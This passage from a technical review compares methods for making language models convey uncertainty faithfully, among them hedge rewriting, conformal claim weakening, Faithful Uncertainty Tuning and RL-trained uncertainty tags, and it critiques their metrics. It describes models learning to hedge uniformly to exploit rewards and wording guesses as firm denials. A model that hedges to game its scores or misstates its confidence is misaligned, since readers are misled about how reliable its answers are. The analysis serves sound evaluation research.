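| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 43% | 59% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 40% | 45% |

When the method started from the original wording, it cut the calibration error on SQuAD 2.0 by 43%, but the hedges still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling with a positive w doesn't reorder the answers, so by itself it can't raise the AUROC. Repeated samples added information that the original wording lacked, and the AUROC rose on all three datasets. Getting that information requires 20 samples and a rewrite for every answer.

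The paper also reports large gains in "faithfulness", but it uses the word differently from Yona and colleagues. Its measure, Faithfulness Divergence, is the surprise readers would feel on learning whether the answer was right:

FD = (α + β) × KL(belief after ‖ belief before).

The prior belief is the Beta distribution that describes how confident the answer sounds, with concentration α + β. Learning that the answer is right adds 1 to α, and learning that it is wrong adds 1 to β. KL divergence is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The formula doesn't include intrinsic confidence.

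Lower values are better, but hedging every answer equally does well on this measure. If readers took every answer to be 50% likely, the formula would give at most 0.5, whether the answers were right or wrong. With repeated samples as the signal, the rewritten answers averaged between 0.46 and 0.56 for each model and dataset. The improvement in FD therefore can't show that the method hedged the answers that needed it, though the AUROC results suggest that it partly succeeded.

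The method still worked on new subjects, but less well. A correction fitted on MMLU cut the error on TruthfulQA by 34%, compared with 45% for one fitted on TruthfulQA itself. The scoring was not fully independent, because the same three small models rated both the hedges on the list and the rewritten answers. If all three rated "presumably" as more confident than people do, the rewriting program would choose the wrong hedge and the evaluation would miss the error.

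### Making the claim less specific

Conformal methods make a claim less specific instead of hedging it. If a model says that a bridge opened in 1893, a program can change the date to "in the 1890s" or "in the nineteenth century", each of which is true whenever the more specific version is.

The developer first chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and a score for how well supported each version is. The program then uses the most specific version whose score is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer takes questions with known answers and finds, for each one, the lowest threshold that produces a true claim. With 99 such questions, the developer sorts these values and uses the 90th smallest, following the general rule

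position = (number of questions + 1) × (1 − error rate), rounded up.

If new questions come from the same source, at least 90% of the resulting claims will be true on average. This guarantee is about accuracy and doesn't require judging how confident the wording sounds. It doesn't apply to each question separately, so the method could be wrong far more often on medieval bridges than on modern ones. It also stops holding when users start asking about a different subject.

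Conformal rewriting makes answers less detailed. "The bridge opened in the last thousand years" is very reliable but nearly useless, so a developer should also report how specific the answers remain. A hedge count also misses the uncertainty behind these rewrites, since "in the 1890s" contains no epistemic marker even when the program used it because the exact year was uncertain.

### Training on hedged answers

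Developers with access to a model's weights can train it to hedge by itself. In 2024, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Gorur fine-tuned models on answers containing hedges, which they chose according to the estimated probability that each answer was correct. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* describes a similar method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which doesn't need an answer key because it uses the model's intrinsic confidence.

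Suppose a model answers the question about moons ten times, and names Saturn seven times and Jupiter three times. FUT compares each answer with the other nine:

| Answer | Contradicted by | Confidence | Phrase for that range | Training sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 3 of 9 | 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 | "likely" (0.55 to 0.70) | "It is likely that Saturn has the most known moons." |
| Jupiter | 7 of 9 | 1 − 7/9 = 0.22 | "unlikely" (0.20 to 0.30) | "It is unlikely that Jupiter has the most known moons." |

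The phrases come from a table, based on surveys of human readers, that runs from "impossible" for the lowest confidence to "certain" for the highest. Because FUT hedges both answers instead of keeping only the more common one, the model can learn new wording without learning to prefer Saturn more strongly.

The researchers used 5,654 questions from PopQA. They either had another model rewrite the sentence to include the hedge or appended a short phrase such as "It is likely." Creating the training data took 15 hours and training each model took about 2.5 hours, on a single H100 GPU. The table gives the cMFG on other PopQA questions.

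| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt to hedge | Trained, hedge woven in | Trained, hedge appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Hedges woven into the answer worked better for all three models. The gain also held on two other sets of trivia questions, where the 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77. Longer answers and other kinds of tasks remain untested.

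The trained model's accuracy was 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points lower than with the plain prompt. But the researchers counted an answer as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed the film" would count as right if he directed it.

The 13B model used "impossible" or "almost impossible" in 54% of its PopQA answers. When a model names a different director in almost every sample, its confidence in each name is low, and the table assigns it a phrase such as "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." A reader would take that as a firm denial from someone who knows the film, although the model is only guessing. "I don't know, but my guess is Roger Michell" would express its uncertainty better.

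The evaluation is unlikely to catch this problem because GPT-5, the judge that scored how decisive the answers sounded, had example hedges from the training table in its prompt. The researchers also trained a version on different phrases, such as "good chance" and "highly probable", and it scored 0.80, but they added those phrases to the judge's prompt too. The result shows that models can learn another table, but not that readers would interpret whole answers the way the table assumes. Researchers could test that by asking people who haven't seen the table to rate the model's answers.

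### Training a model to flag its doubts

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write the tag `<uncertain>` whenever its reasoning seems unreliable. The tag can appear in the middle of the reasoning, so another program can look up the missing fact before the model answers. A program can also count the tags exactly, so nobody has to judge how confident the wording sounds.

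The researchers used reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No tag | 5 | −2 |
| Tag | 3.5 | 0 |

The rewards depend on whether the answer is right, so the method targets accuracy. If p is the probability of a right answer, the expected reward is 5p − 2(1 − p) = 7p − 2 without a tag and 3.5p with one, so tagging has the higher expected reward when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

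Averaged over six sets of factual questions, the trained model's accuracy was only 28.5%, up from 17.7% before training. It tagged 58.7% of its wrong answers, up from 38.0%, though tagging every answer would be the best policy if it couldn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. At these rates, 1,000 answers would include about 285 right ones, 420 wrong ones with a tag and 295 wrong ones without a tag.

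Guo and colleagues report a much higher figure for a complete system, which sent 88.2% of wrong answers (576 of 653) for a lookup on a single development set. The system also used a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to select which tags trigger a lookup. About 83% of the lookups involved wrong answers, which implies roughly 116 false alarms. Tagging every answer would give a precision equal to the error rate, about 71% on the six datasets, so 83% is less impressive than it sounds.

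The same method worked on a second model, Qwen2.5 7B. However, all the tests used factual questions, and a model trained on rewards from such questions may not recognise unreliable steps in a legal argument or a computer program.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the model to state a confidence score c after its answer. The reward was 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one, so the expected reward is 2cp − c², where p is the probability that the answer is right. This is highest when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

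### Catching a model that hedges everywhere

A model can learn to hedge everywhere if training makes hedging the safe choice. This could happen if the reward penalizes confident errors heavily but gives little credit for confident correct answers, or if the training questions are so obscure that nearly every example contains a hedge. To avoid this, the FUT researchers balanced their examples across ten levels of confidence.

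Uniform hedging would improve a model's scores on some common measures. Suppose a model's intrinsic confidence is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and matches its accuracy, so half its answers are right. The table shows how four ways of wording the same answers would score. It includes the Brier score, the average of (stated confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

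| Wording | cMFG | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion every time, read as 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same hedge every time, read as 50% | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Two hedges, read as 25% and 75% | 0.88 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| A hedge that matches each answer exactly | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

*Higher is better for cMFG and AUROC, and lower is better for ECE and the Brier score.*

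Only AUROC always stays at chance level when a model repeats the same hedge on every answer, so it is the clearest test when the goal is to warn of errors. The Brier score can also reveal uniform hedging, because a constant confidence can't score below accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For the model that Guo and colleagues trained to state its confidence, that limit is 0.358 × 0.642 = 0.23. The model scored 0.166, so its confidence must have been higher on average for correct answers than for wrong ones.

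When hedges are meant to convey intrinsic confidence, a researcher can instead test whether they do by shuffling them randomly among the answers and recalculating cMFG. If every answer has the same hedge, shuffling doesn't change the score. For the 13B model trained with FUT, the published shares of each phrase imply that shuffling would lower cMFG from 0.78 to about 0.63. The model's hedges therefore do follow its confidence, even though its score is barely above the 0.75 for a uniform hedge.

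Even so, that model hedges too much on some answers. Its answers were less faithful than the original model's on 94 of the 932 test questions, and faithfulness fell most where its confidence was high. An average over mostly obscure questions can hide this excess hedging. A test set should therefore include many questions that the model answers identically in all twenty samples, and the researcher should report how often it hedges those answers.
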